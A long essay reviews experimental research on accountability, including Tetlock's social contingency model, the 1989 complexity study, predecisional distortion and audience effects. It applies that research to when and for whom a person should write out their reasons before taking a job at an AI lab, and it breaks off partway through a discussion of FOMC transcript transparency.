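# Writing out one's reasons before joining an AI lab: what research on accountability supports

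## What accountability means and why it matters for joining an AI lab

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's judgments or actions to others. Psychologists have studied it in experiments for more than forty years, often by comparing participants who are told they will have to explain their answers with participants who expect to stay anonymous. Expecting to explain a judgment leads some people to think about it more carefully, while others only get better at defending what they already believe.

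AI labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most advanced AI systems. Some people considering a job at one write out their reasons beforehand, in a private memo or a long message to friends, and some publish their reasons once they have accepted. Research on accountability bears on whether writing out these reasons improves the decision or only helps people defend it.

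Whether to join an AI lab is contested in late 2026, at least among people who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Those in favour argue that the labs will build these systems anyway, and that safety-minded staff can study the strongest models and press for caution from inside, where managers may listen. Those against argue that these staff speed up a dangerous race and make their employers look responsible, while salary, equity and loyalty to colleagues weaken the independent judgment they meant to bring.

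A well-read applicant could write a fluent page for or against joining, so its fluency is little evidence that writing it helped. No experiment has tested the practice on people joining AI labs. The existing research is on other judgments and applies here by analogy, more closely in some respects than in others.

### Accountability before and after a decision

Much of this work comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his collaborators, who treat accountability as having several parts rather than as a single quantity. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) breaks it into a compound question: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for falling short? Two applicants who both have to explain themselves may be in quite different positions if one answers to a curious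 former supervisor and the other to several thousand strangers online.

Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, list four things that can make people feel accountable: being watched, being identifiable as the person who acted, expecting to give reasons, and expecting consequences that depend on how well they perform. An applicant who promises to explain their decision to a friend mainly expects to give reasons. Posting those reasons on a public forum under their own name adds an audience, makes them identifiable and, quite possibly, has consequences for their reputation.

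Timing matters at least as much. *Pre-decisional accountability* is accountability that a person knows about before forming or committing to a position, as when an undecided applicant agrees in March to explain the choice to a former supervisor in April. *Post-decisional accountability* is accountability for a position the person has already taken, as when the applicant signs the contract and a friend then asks why.

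The position can also be a refusal. Someone who has argued online for two years that nobody should work at a lab, and who then receives an offer, already has a public stand to protect. If the research carries over, this person risks defending a refusal just as a new employee risks defending an acceptance.

An *unknown audience* is one whose views on the question the person does not know, so the person cannot tell in advance which answer would please it. Its members may be strangers or old friends, and they may hold very firm opinions.

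### The social contingency model

Tetlock's social contingency model tries to explain why accountability has such different effects in different settings. It goes back to a 1985 essay proposing that researchers picture the decision-maker as a politician. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, the essay assumes that every society faces the problem of holding people to account for their conduct, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock adds that, other things being equal, people prefer the solution that takes the least effort. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) sets out what these assumptions imply for three situations.

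**When people know the audience's views and have not yet committed to a position**, the easy course is to agree with the audience. Tetlock calls this the *acceptability heuristic*, and it saves people the effort of weighing the arguments. In a January 2017 interview with Julie Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that people sometimes shift without noticing, and that some shifts are "elastic-band" ones, where people snap back once the audience has gone. An applicant who expects to explain the decision mainly to friends at the lab may therefore come to favour the job for reasons that have little to do with the job itself. It's unclear how far the applicant's view would snap back after accepting, since they would then see those friends at work every day.

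**When people don't know the audience's views and haven't yet committed to a position**, they cannot easily agree with the audience. They may instead turn to *preemptive self-criticism*, which means looking for objections a critic could raise before settling on a position. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions, paid more attention to the pressures acting on other people, and were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave.

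Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a person facing an unknown audience can take a lazier approach and drift to the middle of the scale, where no reader will disagree very sharply. This seems a real possibility in writing about AI labs. A post that calls the considerations finely balanced might come from someone who has weighed them or from someone who wants to avoid a quarrel.

**When the person has already taken a position**, changing their mind looks weak and conceding points to critics is uncomfortable. They put most of their effort into *defensive bolstering*, which means producing reasons why the position is right and its critics are wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point to a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers had to answer for a failing policy. Those with little job security and a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into the policy. Tetlock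 told Beck that this bolstering makes people more extreme and more rigid.

People can combine these responses. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses at an unknown audience's opinion, shifts towards that guess, and also thinks hard about objections. Personality probably plays some part too. But in the 1989 experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a stand, and the results broadly supported all three predictions. The model remains a reasonable first guide to how a piece of writing is likely to affect its writer.

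### What Lerner and Tetlock concluded in 1999

Jennifer Lerner, a psychologist at Harvard, and Tetlock reviewed the experimental literature in 1999, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that only rather special kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. The best chance of it comes when people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they have formed any opinion, and when the audience fits all of the following:

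- The person does not know its views.
- It is interested in accuracy.
- It is interested in how the person reaches a judgment more than in any specific outcome.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has popularised a shorter version, in which people learn early that they will have to explain themselves, don't know their audience's views, and believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. It omits two conditions, that the audience cares how the decision was made and has a legitimate reason to ask. Both seem important for a decision that strangers may feel entitled to question.

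The timing condition is stricter than it may look. Lerner and Tetlock refer to people who have not formed any opinion, but by the time a lab makes an offer, most applicants have spent weeks on interviews and presumably lean towards accepting. Applicants who haven't signed anything can still refuse, so the accountability is pre-decisional in that sense, but their minds may be much less open than those of the participants in the experiments. It is an open question how much of the benefit remains for people who already lean strongly one way.

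Legitimacy matters because people resist questioners who seem to have no right to ask. Beck quotes the review's warning that people who sense that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. Gill and colleagues, who discuss schools, likewise conclude that accountability can backfire when the people held accountable see it as illegitimate. An applicant would probably accept hard questions about the job from a mentor, but the same questions from a hostile social media account may only make the applicant more determined to take it.

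*Process accountability* means having to justify how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means having to answer for how the decision turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that experiments tend to favour process accountability. People who had to justify their process were less inclined, for instance, to put more resources into a failing course of action. Their probability estimates were also better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

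Patil and colleagues raise a serious doubt about whether these benefits extend outside experiments. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators admired, so they had to find one that almost anybody would accept. Employees in organisations often do know, and can follow those procedures just for show. Similarly, an applicant to an AI lab who knows that the intended readers like numerical probabilities and a section on counterarguments could include both without having used either to decide whether to join.

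Even under good conditions, accountability helps with only some kinds of error. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* describes the benefit as limited to biases that arise when people overlook relevant information or pay too little attention to how they decide. An applicant who has barely thought about other jobs might well notice this while preparing to explain the choice. But even an applicant who thinks carefully cannot know whether the lab's leadership will keep its safety promises in three years.

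There is also direct evidence that accountability can do harm. In some of the studies Tetlock and Mellers collect, it made people take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously. In others, it made them more defensive, more easily distracted by uninformative details, and generally more averse to risk and ambiguity. A person who must justify a choice may pick the option that is easiest to justify, which could be refusing the job or taking it, depending on who will read the reasons.

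Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, ask when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes matters worse. In his 2017 interview with Beck, Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He also said that people need to respect the audience they will answer to, and warned of a big gap between the laboratory and the world.

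*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites figures showing that about 83% of the psychological studies of accountability took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. Its own experiment was somewhat closer to working life because it gave professional regulators a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability led them to spend longer on the case, recall the facts more accurately and avoid giving undue weight to whatever they had read last. This is mildly encouraging evidence that accountability helps professionals, but the regulators were judging someone else's conduct in an artificial case, and neither a salary nor new colleagues depended on their answer.

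In the regulators' case, it is also unclear what would count as an "improved" decision. When information is incomplete and norms conflict, it may be impossible to establish the right answer even afterwards, so researchers judge the quality of the process instead, such as whether people used all the evidence and weighed it sensibly. The same limit applies to taking a job at an AI lab, so the research can support a claim that someone considered the choice more fully but cannot show that they chose correctly.

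### The decision memo, the circulated draft and the joining statement

People who write about taking these jobs produce several kinds of document, and the model has different implications for each.

A *decision memo* is a written case for and against the options, drafted while the applicant can still refuse. That timing is favourable, but a memo that nobody will read or ask about involves no accountability in the psychologists' sense. Writing it may still help, for example by making an awkward consideration harder to forget, but the experiments on accountability are not evidence for that. They become relevant if the applicant arranges, before starting to write, to explain the reasoning to someone later.

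A draft shown to others before deciding does have an audience, so its effect depends largely on who the readers are and what the applicant knows about them. If they all work at the lab, or all think that nobody should, the applicant knows what they would like to read and risks relying on the acceptability heuristic. The way readers ask may matter too. Patil and colleagues observe that changing a few words can turn a demand to "justify/defend your views" into a friendly request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". Little research has examined the effects of such small signals, but the friendlier wording takes readers no extra effort.

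A *joining statement* is a published text in which someone explains why they have joined or will join an AI lab. In most cases the author is accountable for a decision already made, and knows roughly what the new employer and the best-known critics think. According to the model, the author therefore has strong reasons to bolster that decision, and perhaps to slant the account towards the readers whose approval matters most. The stated reasons may still be true and the decision a good one. A joining statement can be an honest record of careful thought from months earlier, and publishing it may help others who face the same choice.

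It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. Tetlock made a similar point to Beck about politicians. When a politician refuses to budge, one observer may call it rigid and another may call it principled. A single text can also change from one kind of document to another. An applicant might write a memo in May, show it to two friends in June, then sign a contract and post a revised version in July. The July revisions are post-decisional, even if most of the sentences date from May.

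## When to write: before taking a position

If the social contingency model is right, an applicant who writes down reasons for joining a lab before deciding will think differently from one who does so afterwards, though what they write may look much the same. The closest test of this is the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues.

### The 1989 experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked them about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, capital punishment, and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. Everyone had five minutes per issue to write down all their thoughts and feelings about it. They also rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. Four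 groups wrote first, and the other four rated first.

The four groups in each set had different expectations about who would hear their views. The first group expected nobody to, because the experimenter promised them anonymity and said that researchers at another institution would analyse the answers. The second group expected to explain and justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant whose views they didn't know. The last two groups also expected a taped conversation, but with someone they knew to be consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

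Accountable participants, like all the others, were promised that their written thoughts would stay confidential. Their partner would receive only the ratings. The thought lists are therefore more like notes made before a difficult conversation than a public post. This supports the comparison with a decision memo, which is usually private too.

### How the researchers scored the texts

Two trained scorers rated each text for *integrative complexity*, a score from 1 to 7 for how many distinct perspectives a text recognises and how far it connects them. Tetlock and colleagues print examples on capital punishment:

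- A text with a score of 1 called the practice barbaric, cited the commandment against killing, and wondered why some people had such trouble understanding this.
- A text with a score of 3 began "I'm of two minds on this issue." Its author felt that some crimes cry out for the ultimate penalty but worried about executing an innocent person, and left the two thoughts side by side.
- A text with a score of 5 connected them. Its author explained that victims and criminals see the question differently, allowed that leniency is sometimes justified, and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain.

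Nobody in the experiment scored 7, which requires a grasp of complex trade-offs between values.

The score does not depend on which side a text takes. "Nobody should help to build these systems" and "somebody worse will take the job if I don't" would both score 1 if the writer said nothing else.

The researchers also calculated a *balance index*. Two judges sorted each person's thoughts into liberal, conservative and neutral, and the index is the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever is larger, divided by the total. An applicant who listed six thoughts in favour of joining, three against and one neutral would score 0.6. If all ten favoured joining, the score would be 1. In the experiment, texts with higher complexity had much lower balance indices (a correlation of −0.80), so the two measures mostly capture the same thing. Because the index only counts thoughts, three trivial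 objections lower it as much as three serious ones.

### What they found

The table gives the average for each group. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, wrote first | Complexity, rated first | Balance, wrote first | Balance, rated first | Attitude, wrote first | Attitude, rated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
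| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote before rating the policies, those who expected an unknown audience wrote the most complex texts, scoring 2.05 for complexity compared with 1.56 for those who expected no audience. Among people who had already rated the policies, those who expected an unknown audience wrote simpler texts than those who expected none (1.39 compared with 1.64). Expecting to explain themselves therefore seems to have led people to think in more complex ways before they took a position and in simpler ways afterwards.

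People who knew their audience's views moved towards them, but only if they wrote before rating the policies. The average attitude was 5.49 for those expecting a liberal, 4.37 for those expecting a conservative, and 4.80 for those expecting nobody. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the acceptability heuristic was close to automatic and had expected the shift in either order. People preparing to meet a liberal seem to have thought of liberal considerations and then rated the policies accordingly. When the researchers controlled for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift shrank but did not disappear. This complicates the advice to write early, because an applicant who writes early for readers with known views may think their way to those readers' conclusion.

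All the accountable participants, including those who rated first, learned about the conversation before they took any stand. Their accountability was therefore pre-decisional by the usual definition, and the experiment varied when they wrote. An applicant who promises in March to explain the choice in April, says yes to the lab, and only then starts writing is in much the same position as the people who rated first, who scored 1.39. Those people may have weighed the objections in their heads before rating and had only the justifications left to write down. The experiment cannot exclude this, but they did not shift towards a known audience either, which suggests that they had done little preparation by that point.

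People's thinking narrowed only when they had taken a stand and also expected to answer for it. Those who rated the policies anonymously before writing scored 1.64, not significantly different from the 1.56 of those who wrote first. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted a drop here too, on the theory that people like to feel consistent even when nobody is watching. On this evidence, writing "probably yes, about 60%" in a private note does less to narrow an applicant's thinking than telling five friends the same thing.

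The gains are also small in absolute terms. The average score rose by half a point on a seven-point scale, from nearly one-sided to just short of recognising a second perspective. Individuals varied little on this measure, so the difference is large by a standard psychologists often use (the reported figures imply almost 0.9 of a standard deviation), but the typical text in the best group was still quite simple. Participants had five minutes per issue. Someone who spends a weekend on a memo will presumably start from a higher level, and it is unclear whether accountability would improve their reasoning further.

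Complexity is not accuracy either. An applicant could write a text worth a 5 and still misjudge the lab.

### When people learn that they will have to explain

Three earlier experiments by Tetlock's group varied when people learned they were accountable, which the 1989 experiment held fixed. Some participants learned it before they saw the evidence and others only afterwards.

The first, in 1983, used evidence from a murder trial. People who read such evidence tend to show a *primacy effect*, giving more weight to whatever they read first. Accountable participants remembered more of the evidence and did not show the effect. According to the summary by Psych Safety, this held only for people who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence.

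The second study, in 1985, concerned a common mistake in judging other people. When a student writes an essay defending an assigned position, readers still tend to conclude that the student believes it. Accountable readers made this mistake less often because they paid more attention to the pressure on the writer. Applicants face a similar problem when a lab employee praises the company at a recruiting event, since the employee may be sincere but is also doing a job.

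The third study is the most relevant to whether accountability makes judgments more correct. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more, so the predictions could be checked. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their responses formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately, and had more appropriate confidence in their predictions than participants who stayed anonymous or who learned they would have to justify their responses only after reading the first 16 answers.

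The psychologist John Ruscio reviewed all three experiments in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000). He noted that people who learned late that they were accountable judged no differently from people who were not accountable at all. A plausible reason is that those told late had formed an impression while reading casually and could not then read the evidence afresh.

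Together with the 1989 results, this suggests two deadlines. People need to know, before they take in the evidence, that they will have to explain themselves, and they need to write before they take a position. People who miss the first deadline seem to lose the benefit, and those who miss the second may write something more one-sided than if nobody had asked them to. An applicant who waits until after the last interview to arrange a talk with a mentor has met the second deadline but probably not the first, because they have already read the lab's safety policy, met the team and heard the pitch.

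### Later tests

Other researchers have since tested parts of this, with weaker results.

Ruscio asked 112 undergraduates to predict 100 men's antisocial scores on a psychological inventory from their scores on other personality scales. For each prediction, the students also gave a range that was meant to contain the true score 75% of the time. Half the students expected to justify their strategy in a taped discussion in front of their peers. Every student was overconfident. The typical student's ranges contained the true score only 38% of the time, and no student got above 62%.

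Accountability did not make the students' predictions more accurate. It led them to set more realistic ranges, but only when all the clues they received were good predictors. When some clues were weak, this benefit disappeared, even though the students knew which ones were weak. This is discouraging for applicants, whose evidence about a lab typically mixes a few strong facts with a lot of weak material, such as how friendly the interviewers were, and who aren't told which is which.

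The essay finding also has limits. *Judgeability Concerns* (Corneille, Leyens and colleagues, 1999) reports three studies with students in Belgium. Accountability worked well when students knew only that somebody had been obliged to write against euthanasia and didn't see the essay. Half or more of the accountable students then declined to guess what the writer really thought. When students read a strong essay, accountability often failed. In the last study, it made readers more cautious if they believed that the essay came from a linguistics exercise on figures of speech. It made no difference if they believed that the essay came from a psychology seminar, where the text seemed to reveal something about its author. That study had only 40 participants, but it suggests that accountability makes people wary of thin evidence and does much less against vivid evidence that seems relevant, which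 an afternoon with a lab's safety team may well provide.

The closest attempt to repeat the 1989 study is an undergraduate thesis at the University of Montana. Ploger (2018), in *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some were guaranteed anonymity, while others expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know. The accountable students' answers were not significantly more complex (p = .324). A sample of that size should be easily large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in 1989, so the effect is probably smaller than it first appeared, or depends on circumstances that differed between the two studies.

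However, accountable students were much more likely to drop out (p = .007), so those who stayed may not have been comparable with the anonymous group. It is hard to know which way this biased the result. Like the students who dropped out, an applicant who promises a memo to a demanding reader might never write it. In 1989, accountable participants had reported feeling more nervous but also having more fun. Ploger suggests that accountability sometimes just makes people less willing to express controversial views.

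None of these later studies compared early with late notice. Ruscio left out the late condition because the earlier experiments had found that late notice had no effect. The advice on timing therefore rests largely on work from Tetlock's own group. I would give it moderate weight on that basis alone, but separate research on how preferences form also supports it.

### When an applicant has really decided

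In the experiments, people took a position at a known moment, when they marked a scale. But getting a job takes weeks or months, and the job becomes steadily harder to refuse during that time.

| Stage | What the applicant has done | What refusing would now involve |
|---|---|---|
| First conversations | Asked questions, perhaps met a recruiter | Not replying to an email |
| Interviews | Prepared, met possible colleagues, told some friends | Withdrawing, and explaining why to those friends |
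| Offer | Learned the salary and terms, perhaps slowed other applications | Turning down something definite |
| Verbal yes | Given their word to the hiring manager | Going back on it |
| Signature | Signed a contract, often resigned elsewhere | Breaking an agreement, perhaps with no job to return to |
| Announcement | Told the public, possibly with reasons | Reversing in front of an audience |

J. Edward Russo, a decision researcher at Cornell University, and his collaborators have found that an early favourite starts to influence how people read later evidence well before they commit to anything. They call this *predecisional distortion*. It can therefore begin before someone verbally accepts a job, which is a better candidate for the moment of decision than signing the contract.

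In experiments on predecisional distortion, participants usually read about two options one feature at a time. After each feature, they say how strongly it favours either option and which option is now ahead. Their ratings of each new feature are biased toward the current leader. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, reviews two decades of such experiments and explains the effect as a loop. A good first impression of option A makes A the leader. A's lead makes the next piece of information about A look somewhat better, and often makes information about B look worse, which extends the lead. Participants have even favoured the leader when rating identical features, such as the same renovated interior in two apartments.

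The effect on choices can be large. When experimenters changed only the order of the information, so that participants began by leaning different ways, the share choosing a given option typically moved by 20 to 30 percentage points. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) also found more distortion before a choice than after it, so rationalising after signing is the smaller effect.

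Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, had participants choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each feature before, during and after the choice. As people moved towards an offer, they came to like its features more and the rejected offer's features less. An applicant who writes in a memo that research freedom matters more than salary may have long held that priority, or may have formed it recently because the lab offers research freedom.

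Real applicants also seem to lean early. *Applicant Attitudes across the Recruitment Process* (Swider, 2012) followed job seekers through about five months of recruitment. Within little more than three weeks, their attitudes to the employers they eventually joined differed from their attitudes to those they turned down, and their views of the employers' image differed from the start. The better employer may simply have looked better from the beginning, so this doesn't prove distortion. But *Trying to choose which job you should take* (Alsup, 2022) describes two later studies by Swider and a colleague in which applicants' initial preferences influenced both how they interpreted information about their offers and which offer they took. Swider advised recruiters to become the applicant's favourite as soon as possible.

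Many people considering an AI lab have only one offer and may have no rival option to compare it with. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) extended the work to this case in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. People form an early view of the option as good or bad, then interpret later information to fit that view.

Resolving to keep an open mind does not seem to be enough. Simon, Snow and Read (2004) gave students a complex legal case and told some of them to put off deciding. Those students' views of the individual arguments still shifted to fit together, and so did the views of students who were only trying to memorise the case. An applicant who says "I haven't decided yet" in the fourth week of interviews is probably sincere, but may already be reading the evidence in favour of one side.

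This is compatible with the 1989 finding that taking an anonymous stand did not simplify people's thinking. Participants in that study received no new information after they rated the policies, so they had none to distort. Applicants keep receiving new information for months, and a private leaning can affect how they read all of it.

Accountability also does not reliably prevent distortion. In *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* (2000), Russo, Meloy and Wilks tested 90 auditors from KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company (numbers from INFORMS, *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest*, 2000). They made some participants answerable for their decisions, much as they would be to a supervisor. This reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not at all among the auditors, who distorted less to begin with and seemed to behave as if somebody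 were always checking. Participants seemed unaware that they were distorting information, and so were fully convinced that their choices were sound.

Paying people for accurate answers has not stopped distortion either. DeKay describes one procedure that did, in which people considered detailed descriptions of the relevant attributes, and of how good or bad each could be, before they began to choose. Their evaluations were then harder for an emerging favourite to shift. Alsup reports similar advice from Swider, who suggests seeking out information that contradicts the initial preference and ranking the features of every option. Swider adds that just knowing about the bias "doesn't eliminate it, but it can reduce it slightly".

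Leaning early is not always a mistake. DeKay points out that distortion can save effort and do little harm when the first information is trustworthy, as when a friend with similar tastes recommends a film. Studies of doctors have found no tendency to stick with the first diagnosis, though this may be due to how the researchers asked their questions. For an applicant, a former colleague who has worked at the lab and left is a better source of first impressions than a recruiter, whose job is to make the lab look good early.

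### When to start the memo

The rule that best fits this evidence is to start the memo before the first interview and finish a draft before saying yes to anyone at the lab.

An applicant who starts writing before the first interview can set down what would make any job worth taking, and what would rule one out, while no particular offer is influencing the answer. They can also agree to explain their decision to a reader, so that they go into the interviews knowing they will have to. A page is enough at this stage, because most applications end in rejection and few people will write a long analysis of a job they may never be offered.

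The full draft has to wait for the offer, because the salary, role and team are often unclear until then. It should come before the applicant verbally accepts, and preferably before they tell friends which way they are leaning. If the lab wants an answer within days, asking for another week is probably better than writing faster.

Many people will learn of this rule too late to follow it. Someone who already has an offer can still write before replying, but should assume that their view of the lab has been drifting for some weeks towards the answer they want. Any notes or messages they kept from before the interviews may be a better guide to what they cared about than their memory. Someone who has said yes can still write, but should treat the result as a record of why they accepted.

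## Whom to write for: readers whose views are not known

An applicant who starts the memo early still has to choose someone to explain it to. The 1989 experiment found that people who write early for a reader with known views tend to move towards those views. An applicant who already leans towards accepting may naturally ask a friend at the lab, who knows the place best, and that choice of reader would largely determine the decision.

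In the social contingency model, people look for objections to their own views when they can't tell which answer will please the reader. They do this largely to protect themselves, so it doesn't require an unusually open mind, but they may well stop once they feel ready to discuss their views with the reader.

### The 1983 experiment

Tetlock first tested this in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), a separate study from that year's experiment with murder-trial evidence. Kunka (1985) describes the study in detail in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*. The 1983 study's design was close to that of the 1989 experiment, with the same four kinds of expected audience, but it covered three social issues and all participants wrote down their private thoughts before giving a position.

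People who expected to discuss their views with a partner whose views they didn't know wrote significantly more complex thoughts than any other group. Those who knew their partner's politics wrote no more complex thoughts than those who expected no discussion. This suggests that promising to explain the decision to a known enthusiast or opponent might not improve an applicant's thinking.

People who knew their partner's politics moved their stated positions towards the partner's, but their private thoughts moved considerably less, so some of the shift was probably tact. Tetlock and colleagues later noted that the people who did not shift had written more complex thoughts. This offers at most limited support for writing for someone who disagrees, because in 1989 they found the pattern only among the more conservative participants facing a liberal. Liberals facing a conservative were less self-critical,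 which the researchers attributed to the mostly liberal mood around them. An applicant whose friends nearly all admire the lab may similarly find a lone critic easy to dismiss.

People may also guess at the views of an audience they don't know. In Tetlock's 1983 study, people who didn't know their partner's views gave slightly more liberal answers than people who expected no discussion. The difference was not statistically significant, but Tetlock suspected that those who didn't know had guessed at the likely views of a university student. Guessing is much easier in a field where writers can quickly look up a reader's employer and old posts.

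The benefit of an audience whose views are unknown appeared in both of these experiments but not in Ploger's thesis, which tested the same kind of audience. In all three studies, people gave opinions about public issues and had no decision of their own to make.

### Moral questions

Whether to join a lab is partly a moral question, and Kunka adapted Tetlock's design to moral dilemmas. The 135 participants were liberals, moderates and conservatives. Some expected no discussion, and others expected to justify their answers to a university instructor whom they knew to be liberal or conservative. Kunka left out the audience whose views are unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether such an audience helps people think about moral questions.

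Kunka's results suggest that people don't always agree with an audience whose views they know. Accountable participants tended to move towards the middle, whichever instructor they expected. Liberals and conservatives who expected no discussion took clearly different positions on the issues in the dilemmas, but the differences were not statistically significant among accountable participants. Most of the shifts were small, and only the conservatives expecting a liberal moved significantly when Kunka tested each group separately.

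Kunka also measured how much importance people gave to general moral principles, as opposed to society's existing rules. On a scale from 0 to 44, conservatives averaged 8.1 when they expected no discussion, 11.6 when they expected to talk with a conservative and 13.9 when they expected to talk with a liberal. Liberals averaged about 13 in all three cases. Kunka thought the rise among conservatives more likely showed that they were taking a safe middle position than that they were thinking harder, since people's stated positions had converged in much the same way.

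A proposal by the psychologist Hass, which Kunka describes, may explain why people don't always notice such shifts. Hass suggests that an attitude is better thought of as a range of opinions a person could accept than as a single point. People can present different parts of that range to different audiences without feeling dishonest. An applicant might tell friends at the lab that the job is "probably worth it", tell a critic that they have "serious doubts", and mean both.

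Writing for a known critic could also backfire. According to earlier research that Kunka reviews, people tend to move towards an expected audience's views when the topic matters little to them personally and they have had no chance to prepare. They tend to hold to their own position when the topic matters a lot to them or they have had time to prepare, and both are true of someone writing a memo about their own career. The evidence on preparation is mixed, though, because participants in the 1989 experiment moved towards their audience's views only if they had first had time to write.

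The audience sometimes seems to change the judgment itself. Pennington and Schlenker (1999), in *Accountability for consequential decisions*, had college students judge a cheating case that they believed was real. Students who expected to explain their decision to an official of the university's honor court recommended harsher punishment than those who expected to meet the accused student or no one. In a second experiment, students who expected to meet the professor who had made the accusation also recommended harsher punishment than those who expected to meet the accused student.

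These differences remained even when the students were told, before writing down their decision, that the meeting was cancelled. They no longer had anyone to please, so they had apparently come to see the case from the expected listener's side. This is more worrying for applicants than shifts that reverse once the audience has gone. Someone who spends an evening preparing to explain their doubts to the hiring manager may go on seeing the job as the manager does, even if the call never happens. The students were deciding someone else's fate rather than their own, but they believed that their decision had consequences, which is rare in this research.

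### When the reader's methods are known

An applicant might know more about a reader than the reader's opinion of the labs. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), an experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, suggests that the kinds of argument the reader respects also matter.

The participants worked in research, in account services (which deals with clients) or in creative departments. They judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data on them and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Research and account staff who expected to justify their predictions gave the data more weight than colleagues who did not, while creative staff who expected to justify theirs gave it less. Each group leaned towards the way of deciding that its own department valued, which Brown calls "policy bolstering". Brown warns that this can make it harder for a diverse group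 to agree.

Something similar seems likely among people who work on AI. An applicant may not know whether a former supervisor approves of the labs, but may know that the supervisor trusts numerical estimates and distrusts appeals to conscience. The applicant could then write a memo that carefully estimates their likely impact but leaves out a moral objection that bothers them.

The one clear benefit of accountability in this experiment was that accountable staff noticed when the research data were a poor guide and relied more on their own judgment. But accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. An applicant who feels surer after preparing for a reader should not count that feeling as evidence that the decision is right.

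### Readers who disagree with each other

If writing for one reader with known views sways an applicant toward those views, the applicant could write for two readers who disagree. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures*, distinguish low-effort evasive tactics from a high-effort search for a complex compromise as ways of coping with audiences that disagree. An applicant who has promised to explain the decision both to a friend at the lab and to a friend who campaigns against it might look for a version of the job that meets some of the campaigner's concerns, perhaps with a date for reconsidering. The applicant might also ask the lab for another month and write something too vague for either friend to dispute.

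Having more readers is not necessarily better. Tetlock told Beck that, for governments, answering to too many different parties can lead to "analysis paralysis". An applicant with a week to answer an offer has little time for such delay.

A more structured arrangement comes from the political scientist Alexander George, whose "multiple advocacy" Tetlock singled out in 1985 as a promising subject for research. According to Psych Safety's summary, advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a balanced debate without knowing its leaders' views. Their own positions are obvious, but nobody can win simply by guessing what the leaders want to hear. This suggests that an applicant could hear arguments from a lab employee and a critic, then explain the decision to a third person who has not revealed a view.

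### Publishing as a choice of audience

Publishing adds a large audience that the writer cannot fully control. Some of the best evidence on how this affects serious deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the US Federal Reserve group that sets interest rates. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied how members' behaviour changed when they learned that the public would eventually read what they said.

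Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this only in October 1993, when a congressional committee was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members came to expect the same for new ones. Because the change surprised members, it works as a natural experiment.

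Hansen and colleagues analysed transcripts of 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. They measured how much members said and how often they interjected, and used a statistical model that groups words into topics to estimate what each person was talking about. After 1993, the meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. The economy was also changing and could have changed the discussion by itself, so the researchers compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, on the theory that newer members still had more of their reputation to build.

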